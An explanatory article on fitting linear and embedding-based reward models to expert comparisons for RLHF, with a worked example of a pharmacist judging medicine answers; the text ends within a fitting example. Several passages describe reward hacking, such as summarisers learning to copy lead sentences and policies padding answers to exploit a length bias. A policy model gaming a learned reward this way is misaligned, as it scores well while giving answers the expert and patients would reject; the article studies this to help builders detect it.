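# Learning a reward model from expert feedback with features of query-answer pairs

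## What a reward model learns from experts

A reward model is a function that takes a query and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Its builders fit it to the judgements of experts. They then use it to rank thousands of candidate answers, or to train a language model to write better ones, when the experts don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes reward models as proxy objectives because the score stands in for the experts' judgements.

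A pharmacist who reviews a health service's automated answers to patients' questions about medicines might usually be able to tell which of two answers she would rather a patient received. Asked to explain her choice, she might mention accuracy, warnings and brevity, but be unable to say how many extra words a warning is worth. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report the same difficulty with driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians, and Abbeel and Ng say that they drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights for these factors. A reward model estimates such weights from the expert's judgements, so she does not have to state them.

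### The parts and their names

The patient writes, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a bad back?" This is the query, x, and a complete response to it is an answer, y. The pharmacist is the expert whose judgement the reward model should reproduce. The system that produces the answers is the policy, which is defined by the probability it assigns to each possible answer to each query. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains that a language model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the query.

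A reward model r(x, y) gives each query-answer pair one score. A linear reward does this in two stages. First a feature map φ(x, y) turns the query and the answer, taken together, into a list of d numbers. Then the score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y)

In the simplest version the builder settles φ beforehand, and the expert's judgements determine the weights θ.

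Suppose the builder of the medicines system picks three features, and the pharmacist's preferences follow the weights θ = (2, 1, −0.5). A warning about the two medicines adds two points, a next step adds one, and every hundred words subtracts half a point. Nobody, including the pharmacist, knows these weights at the start. Three possible answers to the lisinopril question score as follows.

| Answer | Warns about this pair of medicines | Gives a next step | Length, in hundreds of words | Score |
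|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains the risk and stops | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B: general advice on back pain, then "see your doctor" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C: explains the risk, suggests asking about paracetamol | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The warning feature depends on the query as well as the answer. The same paragraph on lisinopril and ibuprofen would add nothing to the reward if the query were about hay fever tablets.

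"Linear" describes how the score depends on the weights. The features themselves can be of any kind, such as word counts, the output of a fact-checking program, or an embedding, which is a list of features computed by a neural network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this form of reward in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* and note that φ usually comes from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. Lambert describes a very similar design as common practice, with a small linear layer on top of the model's final hidden state. So most reward models for language are linear in their last step. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed for the sake of the theory, but in practice builders often let training change φ along with θ. A guarantee proved for fixed features does not automatically cover that case.

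### One answer as one action

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a policy by reward, mostly deals with problems of many steps, such as a robot moving repeatedly as its surroundings change. Writing text can also be treated as a problem of many steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and adding that token to the text as the change of state. The transitions are then completely known, but the reward is not, so it has to come from data.

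The pharmacist, however, judges only the finished answer, not its individual tokens, so we can treat the complete answer as a single action. Theorists call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. The player sees a situation (the context), pulls one lever and collects one payout. Here the query is the context and the answer is the lever. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses this setup. A random customer query comes up, the model responds, the reward model scores the pair, and the episode ends. Zhu and colleagues obtain the same setting by reducing the many-step problem to one step with no transitions.

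The bandit view makes the learning problem much smaller, because the reward needs only features of whole query-answer pairs. It also loses information, since a low score for an answer does not show which sentence is dangerous. The bandit view also assumes that the next query is independent of the last answer, but in a conversation the patient's follow-up depends on what she has just read. Including the whole conversation so far in x helps, but the score for each reply still does not account for how the reply affects later turns.

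### Judgements and demonstrations

The pharmacist can judge answers that somebody else produced by picking the better of two, ranking several, or scoring them. She can also write her own answer, called a demonstration. Judgments and demonstrations carry quite different information about θ.

A comparison gives information about how the expert weighs the differences between two answers' features. Subtracting B's row of the table from A's gives (1, −1, −1), so if she prefers A, then, allowing for some noise in her choices, θ₁ − θ₂ − θ₃ is positive. This noise is usually described with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If A's reward is 1.5 higher than B's, she has an 82% chance of choosing A. Each further comparison narrows the range of possible weights, but comparisons can't show that she cares about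 a feature, such as whether an answer mentions kidney function, if none of the answers she sees has it.

An answer the expert writes herself can bring in kidney function, but it comes without a rejected alternative. It shows that she thought the answer good, but not which qualities she would give up for others. The weights θ = (0, 0, 0), which make every answer equally good, are consistent with any demonstration, and so are many more sensible weights that disagree with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) lists this problem of identifying the reward first among four difficulties with demonstrations. The other three are that someone must be able to demonstrate well, that the resulting system struggles to do better than that person, and that people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave. For example, a pharmacist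 with a queue at the counter may write three curt lines but would still mark the system down for doing the same.

An expert needs less skill to judge an answer than to write one. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an evaluator does not have to be a near-optimal performer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

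### Why learn a reward and not only copy the expert

If the pharmacist is willing to write answers, the builder could train a policy to imitate them without learning a reward model. Abbeel and Ng give the classic objection with an example from driving. Copying the expert's path is useless on the next trip because the traffic is different, but the driver's goal carries over. They note that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

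The argument about roads needs a qualification for text, because a language model trained to imitate the pharmacist's answers will also produce something reasonable about a medicine she never covered. But imitation gives the model no way to judge whether one new answer is better than another, and Sun and van der Schaar observe that a policy learned only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour stays within what that record supports. A reward model can score new answers, including ones the pharmacist has never seen. If answer C is one of these, the reward model uses weights learned from other pairs to score it at 2.25, above both A and B, and training can then push the policy towards C.

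Ouyang and colleagues found evidence that this works in practice. They compared four versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3: the original, the original with a carefully chosen prompt, one trained on demonstrations, and one trained further against a reward model. Labellers' preference rose in that order. They even preferred the answers of a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The comparison shows that judgements added something the demonstrations had not supplied, but it does not isolate the effect of the type of feedback, because the reward-trained models started from the demonstration-trained ones and used many extra labels.

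In Ziegler and colleagues' work on news and forum summaries, labellers preferred the trained models' summaries to reference summaries that people had written, so the quality of the human writing had not limited the models. Yet the labellers did not prefer them to a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text. The trained models had learned to copy whole sentences and skip the preamble. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and they suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Similarly, if the pharmacist is busy and skims answers for the word "kidney", her reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that contain it.

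A reward model can score answers it has not seen, but it can also make its worst errors on them. If every answer in the pharmacist's comparisons was about a hundred words long, the data contain almost no information about θ₃, and the model's score for a thousand-word answer is largely a guess.

### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure in which reward models do most of their work. Ouyang and colleagues carried it out in the form that later writers usually take as the standard:

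1. Collect demonstrations and train a pre-trained language model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 queries for this. The result is the starting policy, and it also serves as the reference policy, the fixed model against which later training measures how far the policy has drifted.
2. Collect judgements and fit a reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each query, over about 33,000 queries.
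3. Train the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. This took another 31,000 queries and no human labels at all.

Judging and policy training can alternate, with experts ranking the improved policy's answers to train a new reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues describe practical advantages of keeping the two steps separate. Fitting the reward model is an ordinary supervised learning problem, the builder can test the reward model before training a policy on it, and the policy can train on queries that no expert has seen.

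The policy reflects the judgement of the people who labelled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure matched GPT-3 to the stated preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and they do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

### Where the method comes from

The statistical part is about a century old. In the late 1920s Zermelo rated chess players by giving each a strength and setting the odds of a win equal to the ratio of the two players' strengths. Bradley and Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Bradley came to it from taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, presents the method as one for experiments that have no natural measuring scale, and the pharmacist is in much the same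 position. In one example from 1952, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet once in ten comparisons and the other seven times in ten, so the pooled results showed no clear difference between the diets. Springall later wrote the logarithm of an item's strength as a weighted sum of measured variables, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model*, which today would be called a linear reward for comparisons.

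In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to infer a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, using linear approximations when there were too many situations to tabulate. Abbeel and Ng then assumed that the reward is linear in known features of the driving situation, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's. They prove that this policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover the expert's weights on the features.

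Work on learning behaviour from preferences began around 2011 with small problems and hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip in each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

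Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, using a version of GPT-2. They returned to a linear form, starting each reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding, and then trained the whole network. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a text, while summarisation used 60,000. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the same approach on the varied requests that customers sent to OpenAI.

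### The builder's choices

The builder of a reward model for the medicines system has to choose the features first, because the model cannot learn a distinction that φ does not record, however much time the expert gives. The builder then chooses the form of the feedback, whether comparisons, rankings, ratings or written answers, and makes an assumption about how the pharmacist's choices depend on her reward. Because her time is limited, the builder must also decide which queries and answers to spend it on. Adding a second pharmacist raises the roast-pork problem, and the builder has to choose between averaging the two and modelling each of them. The builder can then train the policy on the score, after setting how far it may drift from the reference policy. The builder also has to look for answers that score well but that the pharmacist would reject, and use them to revise the features or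 ask her new questions.

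## Choosing features of the query and the answer

The medicines system has three features so far, for the warning, the next step and the answer's length. The builder could add more by hand, have people or a language model score answers on named qualities, or use thousands of numbers from inside a language model. Those numbers can stay fixed, or training can adjust them along with the weights. Features taken from inside a language model require less thought to choose and usually predict the expert's choices better, but they make it harder to tell what the reward depends on.

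### Features written by hand

A hand-made feature is a small program. Measuring length takes one line of code. The warning feature takes more, because the program has to find the medicines named in the query, look the pair up in a table of interactions, and check that the answer mentions the danger. The main drawback is the time the builder has to spend on this work, which has to be repeated for every new field.

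Anyone can read the weights. If a warning raises the score by 2 points and each hundred words lowers it by half a point, the pharmacist would accept up to 400 extra words to get a warning. She could not have given that figure beforehand, but she can judge whether it is absurd.

Hand-made features can also supplement a language model. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) fine-tuned ten language models to predict which of two AI assistant replies people preferred in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They used LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. None of the ten exceeded 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best model reached 0.84 after they added four features: the reply's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the query.

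This is a little surprising, since a model given the whole reply already has the information to estimate its length or detect a refusal. Apparently the fine-tuned models did not fully use that information. A feature can predict a choice without being the reason for it, so the gain does not show that the raters cared about length.

### Why the query and the answer must enter together

Three of Oprea and Bâra's four features describe only the reply. A reward built only from such features cannot distinguish a good answer to one question from a good answer to another, and adding features that describe only the query does not help.

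Suppose the builder applies an embedding e to the query and the answer separately. The obvious next step is to join the two lists and give every number a weight, so that r(x, y) = a·e(x) + b·e(y). For two answers to the same query, the difference in reward is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = b·e(y₁) − b·e(y₂)

The query's term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The comparisons therefore carry no information about a, and the model ranks answers in the same order for every query. If it ranks answer C, on the risk of ibuprofen with lisinopril, above a note that hay fever tablets can cause drowsiness, it also does so when the patient asks about hay fever tablets. More comparisons won't fix this. The builder may not notice the problem, because experts tend to prefer clear and polite answers whatever the question, and the model can learn that preference from e(y).

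A bilinear reward removes the problem by multiplying the two embeddings:

r(x, y) = e(x)ᵀ W e(y) = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ eᵢ(x) eⱼ(y)

W is a table with one weight for each pair of numbers, one from the query's embedding and one from the answer's. The reward is still linear in its weights, with the products eᵢ(x)eⱼ(y) as the features. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first equal to 1 for texts about blood pressure and the second equal to 1 for texts about hay fever, and both 0 otherwise. If W is 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, answer C now scores 2 for the lisinopril query and 0 for the hay fever query, and the note on drowsiness scores 0 and 2.

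The similarity e(x)·e(y) between query and answer is the special case in which W has equal weights on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It rewards answers that stay on the subject of the query. With a full W, the reward model can also learn to reward an answer about kidneys when the question is about a bad back.

With two embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, a full W has 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, weights. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, recall the standard result that the best achievable squared error in the estimated reward differences is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of comparisons. Ten thousand comparisons are therefore far too few to estimate a full W.

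In the low-rank version, W is AᵀB, where A and B have only a few rows. Each matrix compresses one of the embeddings to a short list of numbers, and the reward is the dot product of the two lists. With 16 numbers in each list, this takes 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 weights. But the reward is no longer linear in all the weights together, because it multiplies the weights in A by those in B, so a fitting program can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Holding one matrix fixed while fitting the other makes the reward linear in the weights being fitted. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same form, but to pair the characteristics of the person judging with φ(x, y).

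Most builders of language reward models get joint features more simply, by joining the query and the answer into one text, running a language model over it, and taking the hidden state at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only that state depends on every word of both. This requires running the model on every new pair, whereas a builder who embeds answers separately can embed each one once and reuse it for every query. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) computes an embedding of the answer given the query, and then also uses the query to weight each dimension.

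Joint features let the reward depend on the query, but training may still produce weights that give the query little influence. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) addresses this with a decoder that tries to reconstruct the query's embedding from the answer. The reconstruction quality indicates how closely the answer fits the query, and the method uses this score when training the reward model on 70,000 pairs.

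### When a feature is missing

If the pharmacist cares about something that φ does not record, some of its influence will show up in the fitted weights of recorded features that tend to accompany it.

Suppose the pharmacist values accuracy, here a correct warning, but the builder records only length. Her real weights are still 2 for the warning and −0.5 for each hundred words. In every comparison, only one answer has the warning, and the two answers differ in length by a hundred words. Warnings add words, so the answer with the warning is longer in 90% of the pairs.

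When the answer with the warning is longer, its reward is 1.5 higher and the pharmacist picks it 82% of the time. When it is shorter, its reward is 2.5 higher and she picks it 92% of the time. Over all the pairs, she picks the longer answer with probability 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 74%. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature fits this with a weight of log(0.74/0.26), or about +1.06 per hundred words, even though she dislikes length.

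Collecting more pairs of the same kind only makes the estimate converge to 1.06. The model may still predict the pharmacist's choices fairly well as long as new answers resemble the old ones, but a policy's answers need not stay similar during training. If the policy pads an answer with 400 words of pleasantries, the learned reward rises by more than 4 points while the pharmacist's own reward falls by 2.

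Adding the warning feature corrects the estimate, because the model can then use the 10% of pairs in which the answer with the warning was shorter. Without such pairs, the data would determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.5, not each weight.

A language model's embedding is much less likely to lack a feature altogether, but it has thousands of numbers, so many features can explain the same choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both explanations are equally plausible if the features include both class size and alphabetical order.

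This happens in practice with length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model on 40,000 comparisons and tested it on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. It picked the better answer 33.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Scores on named attributes

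One way to reduce the number of possible explanations is to describe each answer by its scores on a few named attributes, such as accuracy, helpfulness and verbosity. Usually, people rate a set of answers on each attribute, the builder trains a model to predict the ratings, and the predictions serve as features.

The pharmacist could read such a reward easily. But in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that the ratings are expensive, since each answer needs one for every attribute, and that raters vary more when they give absolute marks. They also point out that the attribute scores are themselves opaque. If a neural network gives an answer 0.8 for accuracy, the score doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

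Wojtowicz and colleagues get the attributes from a language model instead of from raters. They show it pairs of options and ask for reasons to choose each one, then have it condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. The language model then judges which option in a pair is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns those judgements into scores. Finally, a regression finds the direction in a frozen Qwen3-Embedding-8B embedding that best predicts each score. The method thus replaces the embedding's 4,096 unnamed features with 10 or 15 named ones.

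In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, a model fitted to the named dimensions predicted people's remaining choices better than one fitted to random directions. After each choice, participants could also read a description of what the system had inferred and correct it, and these corrections improved the predictions further. The pharmacist could strike out "prefers longer answers" in the same way.

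The evidence is more limited for answers to queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues' named dimensions covered 14–17% of the variation between options in the embedding for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language models' responses. For those responses, they covered only 14% as much variation as the best possible 15 directions would. Low coverage may not be a problem, because people may not care about most of the differences between two answers. But neither experiment with people used language-model responses, so it is unknown whether the missing 94% includes differences that experts care about.

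### Frozen embeddings

The builder can also use a language model's hidden state as φ(x, y) instead of named features. The builder then fits only the weights θ and leaves the language model unchanged, but can inspect very little of the resulting reward model. The pharmacist can't interpret a weight of 0.03 on the 1,417th number in the hidden state, so she can only study the reward model's scores on examples.

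Sun, Shen and colleagues made the fullest case for this approach in *Reusing Embeddings* (2025). They used the queries from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, 40,000 for each of the two tasks, and had three language models write ten answers to each. Existing reward models, rather than people, then labelled pairs of these answers. Sun and colleagues added errors to the labels at overall rates of about 45%, 40%, 30% and 5%, with more errors where two answers were close in value. They used between 500 and 10,000 labelled pairs.

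They compared fine-tuned language models with small models whose inputs were 2,048-number embeddings from Gemma 2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model. One of the small models was a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 weights. The times below cover training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000.

| Reward model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees on embeddings | CPU | 8 seconds |
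| Small network on embeddings | CPU | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPU | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | GPU | 4,755 seconds |

The small network was thus about 170 times faster than fine-tuned Gemma 2B, and on cheaper hardware. The speedup is even greater in evaluation. Testing a method on three language models and two tasks, with 500 answers to each of 2,000 queries in each case, requires scoring six million answers. Sun and colleagues estimate that this can take a two-billion-parameter reward model over 100 hours on a GPU. With stored embeddings, scoring one language model's answers on one task typically takes less than a minute. This speed let them train 12,000 models within a day for a study of ensembles.

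The times exclude computing the embeddings. Sun and colleagues argue that this takes no extra computation because the embeddings are a by-product of generating the answers. That holds if the same model generates the answers and the embeddings. In their experiments, however, Gemma 2B computed the embeddings for answers generated by Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, which takes one separate run over each answer.

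The models built on embeddings were consistently more accurate than fine-tuned GPT-2, and their accuracy varied less from run to run. They matched or beat fine-tuned Gemma 2B when labels were few or poor. As the labels became more accurate and more numerous, they still matched Gemma 2B on the Harmless data but fell behind it on the Helpful data. This is probably because harmlessness often shows in an answer's general character, which a hidden state captures well, while helpfulness depends on details that fine-tuning can bring out.

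Two aspects of the experiment limit how well its results apply to the pharmacist. The labels came from other reward models, whose judgements may be easier to predict from a language model's embedding than a person's would be. The small network and the decision trees are also both nonlinear, so the results support using frozen embeddings more directly than they support taking a weighted sum of them. Sun and colleagues concede that deep learning has mostly succeeded by training features and predictor together, and that their argument may stop holding as computing gets cheaper.

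Tests suggest that much depends on the model that supplies the embedding. *OR Else* (2026) put a small network of about a million weights on a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and trained the small network on 8,000 pairs. The network picked the preferred answer in only 60–61% of those same pairs. With too little data, a network normally does well on its training pairs and badly on new ones. Poor results on the training pairs suggest instead that the features don't record enough information or that the labels are very noisy.

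Work with images has produced better results. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) fits a single linear layer to frozen models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that read both images and text, and reports accuracy similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o on standard tests. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.733 overall on one of them, though the paper cautions that the test's safety and bias category mostly reflects answer length. *DiT-Reward* (2026) freezes an image generator and trains a reward head of about 10 million weights on it. The resulting model agreed with human preferences between 57.5% and 78.0% of the time on four benchmarks.

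The builder also has to choose which layer to take features from. The last layer is the usual choice, but it is used to predict the next token, and information about the quality of the whole answer may be easier to extract from an earlier layer. The probes in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* read a layer 4 to 12 places before the end, and Zhang and colleagues take features from the middle of the model. Trying several layers takes little compute when the model stays frozen.

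### Training the embedding together with the weights

Most reward models for language still train the embedding too, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. *CRISP* (2026), which models cultural norms of propriety, adjusts every weight of a Qwen3 model along with those of the new linear layer. Training the embedding can strengthen a distinction that it originally barely recorded, such as whether a warning applies to a particular pair of medicines. This requires a GPU and, for larger models, hours of computation. The linear layer's weights also lose what little meaning they had, because training changes the numbers they multiply.

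Training the embedding can do harm when there is little data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compares a fully trained model with one whose embedding is frozen, using 8,000 pairs. On new pairs from the same source, the trained model was right 66.1% of the time and the frozen one 62.2%. On a different test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the trained model scored 65.1% and the frozen one 68.8%. On a third test they were level. Training had fitted the embedding to the 8,000 pairs and distorted features that were useful elsewhere. According to the paper, the trained model can overtake the frozen one when the dataset is large enough. The paper's own method trains the whole model but limits how far the hidden states drift. It beat both of the others on all three tests, with 69.0%, 71.9% and 69.8%.

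*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a further reason to freeze the language model. Its method updates the reward model repeatedly during policy training, and retraining the whole network each time would take too much compute, so it updates only the head. The paper also argues that the language model has already learned general features from a vast amount of text, while the head depends entirely on the preference data.

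The builder can also train part of the network. *LoRe* (2025), which shares features across raters, describes a progression from training only the final layer, to learning a transformation of the frozen embedding, to adjusting the earlier layers with LoRA. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) freezes the early layers of models as small as 400 million parameters and trains the rest. These models rivalled others more than 175 times their size on reasoning and safety, but the best training method varied by subject. No single small model did well on every subject, though this might not matter to a builder who needs a reward only for questions about medicines.

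The pharmacist may have time for a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, so a frozen embedding from a strong model is the sensible place to start. Training the embedding becomes more worthwhile as the number of reliable comparisons grows.

### Sparse features

An expert probably cares about only a few of the thousands of features in an embedding. Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable error falls from the order of d/n to the order of k·log(d/k)/n. With 2,048 features of which 20 matter, k·log(d/k) is about 93, so the same accuracy requires about a twentieth as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

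The method that reaches this rate exactly has to try every possible set of 20 features, of which there are more than 10⁴⁷. In practice, the builder adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. Yao and colleagues show that this comes close to the best rate if the comparisons vary enough in the relevant directions. They also report that sparse methods predict better on language-model data.

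The theory assumes that the preference is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of the features the builder has. The pharmacist's preference may be sparse in features such as warnings and next steps, but a hidden state can encode "contains a warning" across hundreds of its numbers, and then no small set of those numbers can capture the preference.

A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to find better units for describing hidden states. It expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, which it learns from ordinary text without preference labels. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as computer code or offensive language.

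*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such directions to train a reward model on only about 1,000 labelled pairs. It counts how often each direction is active in preferred and in rejected answers, and keeps the 128 most typical of each group. The resulting 256 numbers go into a small network, while the language model stays frozen. With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method was the most accurate of the reward models tested on truthfulness and beat most of them on two safety datasets, with less than 1% of the trainable weights. The others were language models fine-tuned on the same small datasets, and fine-tuning tends to do badly with so little data.

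Zhang and colleagues keep the reward linear, as a weighted sum of features. In their largest model, a trained autoencoder expands the hidden state halfway up an eight-billion-parameter Llama model into about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, against 71.8 for a strong conventional model of similar origin. Replacing the autoencoder with a random layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features contributed to the result. Zhang and colleagues also trained the lower half of the language model on 80,000 preference pairs, so these scores do not show how well sparse features of a frozen model would perform.

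They also show that a builder can edit such a reward. They picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and the other scores hardly changed. If the pharmacist thought that warnings counted for too little, the builder could in principle increase their weight in the same way, without collecting new comparisons.

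How well such edits work depends on how accurately the features are named. GPT-4o named each feature from passages in which the feature was active. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but the passages that Zhang and colleagues list for it include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. Raising its weight to encourage ethical answers might well encourage polite sign-offs. The pharmacist should therefore read the passages as well as the label. She can also do this for a conventional reward model. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained reward model and looks for the features related to safety.

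Duan and colleagues build sparsity into training instead. Their reward is a sum of products of non-negative features and weights, and training pushes most of them towards zero. On the pairs with longer wrong answers, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. On the original RewardBench, the model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000. This reduction in data is about as large as the theory of sparse weights suggests, though the theory does not strictly apply because they also train the embedding.

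## Fitting the reward to comparisons, rankings and ratings

Once the features are fixed, the builder needs to find weights that explain the expert's choices. If the reward is linear and the feedback consists of comparisons, this is a logistic regression, which standard software fits in seconds. The software can also estimate the uncertainty in each weight, which matters a lot when the expert has made only a few dozen comparisons.

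### Comparisons as a logistic regression

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the expert prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If the reward is linear, the difference in reward between the two answers is θ·z, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) is the difference between their feature lists. The probability P that the expert prefers y₁ is then σ(θ·z), which is a logistic regression on z. It has no intercept, because swapping the answers must turn P into 1 − P. A builder who suspects that the expert tends to pick whichever answer comes first on the screen can add an intercept to measure that tendency.

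*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) explains that features are essential in reward modelling because each answer usually takes part in only one comparison. In a public contest between chatbots, 130 language models had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons each, on average, which is enough to estimate a separate strength for each model. In reward modelling, N answers usually give only N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate strength for each answer takes at least the order of N log N. When the features have the same weights for all answers, every comparison helps to score every answer, including answers that nobody has compared.

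To fit the weights, put the preferred answer first in every pair, so that zᵢ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. If the choices are independent, the probability of all n of them is the product of the σ(θ·zᵢ). Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make this product largest, which is the same as minimising the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log σ(θ·zᵢ)

A pair for which the model predicts the expert's choice with 99% probability adds only 0.01 to the loss. A coin toss adds 0.69, and a choice to which the model gave 1% adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss is

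∇L(θ) = −Σᵢ (1 − σ(θ·zᵢ)) zᵢ

Fitting moves the weights against this gradient, so each pair pushes them towards the features of the preferred answer. The push is strong when the model gave that choice a low probability and nearly zero when the probability was close to one. The loss is convex, so any minimum is the best possible fit, which is not true of the low-rank rewards in the previous section.

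### What comparisons cannot identify

When two answers to the same query are compared, any part of the reward that depends only on the query cancels, as with the joined embeddings in the previous section. So r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit comparisons within one query equally well for any function c.

This doesn't matter if the builder only wants the best answer to a given query, but it does if the health service wants to send out good answers automatically and pass poor ones to a person. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that Bradley-Terry scores reflect relative preference and give no trustworthy threshold for accepting an answer. A linear reward gives scores that look comparable across queries, but the builder has to assume that c(x) is zero to trust them. Ratings can supply the missing information, and so can comparisons across queries, which a later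 section covers.

The overall size of the reward weights depends partly on how consistently the expert chooses. If she chose more erratically while valuing the same things, every weight would shrink by the same factor. The ratio of two weights would stay the same, so it describes how much of one feature she would give up for more of the other.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) interprets the fitted reward as the logarithm of the expert's probability distribution over answers, plus an unknown constant. If the expert follows the Bradley-Terry model, we can think of her as choosing between two answers in proportion to their probabilities under this distribution. In a simulation with about 33,000 pairs, a small neural network trained only on the choices recovered a distribution with two separate peaks.

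### Twenty comparisons

Suppose a hospital pharmacist who likes fuller explanations joins the project. He makes twenty comparisons, and the builder fits a smaller reward to them with two features: accuracy points from a fact-checking program, and length in hundreds of words.

| Difference in (accuracy, length) | Comparisons | Times he prefers the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): one more point, same length | 10 | 8 |
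| (1, −1): one more point, a hundred words shorter | 10 | 6 |

With two kinds of pair and two weights, the model can match both frequencies exactly. The first row requires σ(θ₁) = 0.8, so θ₁ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386. The second requires σ(θ₁ − θ₂) = 0.6, so θ₁ − θ₂ = ln 1.5 = 0.405 and θ₂ = ln 4 − ln 1.5 = 0.981. Under these weights, an accuracy point is worth about as much to him as 141 extra words.

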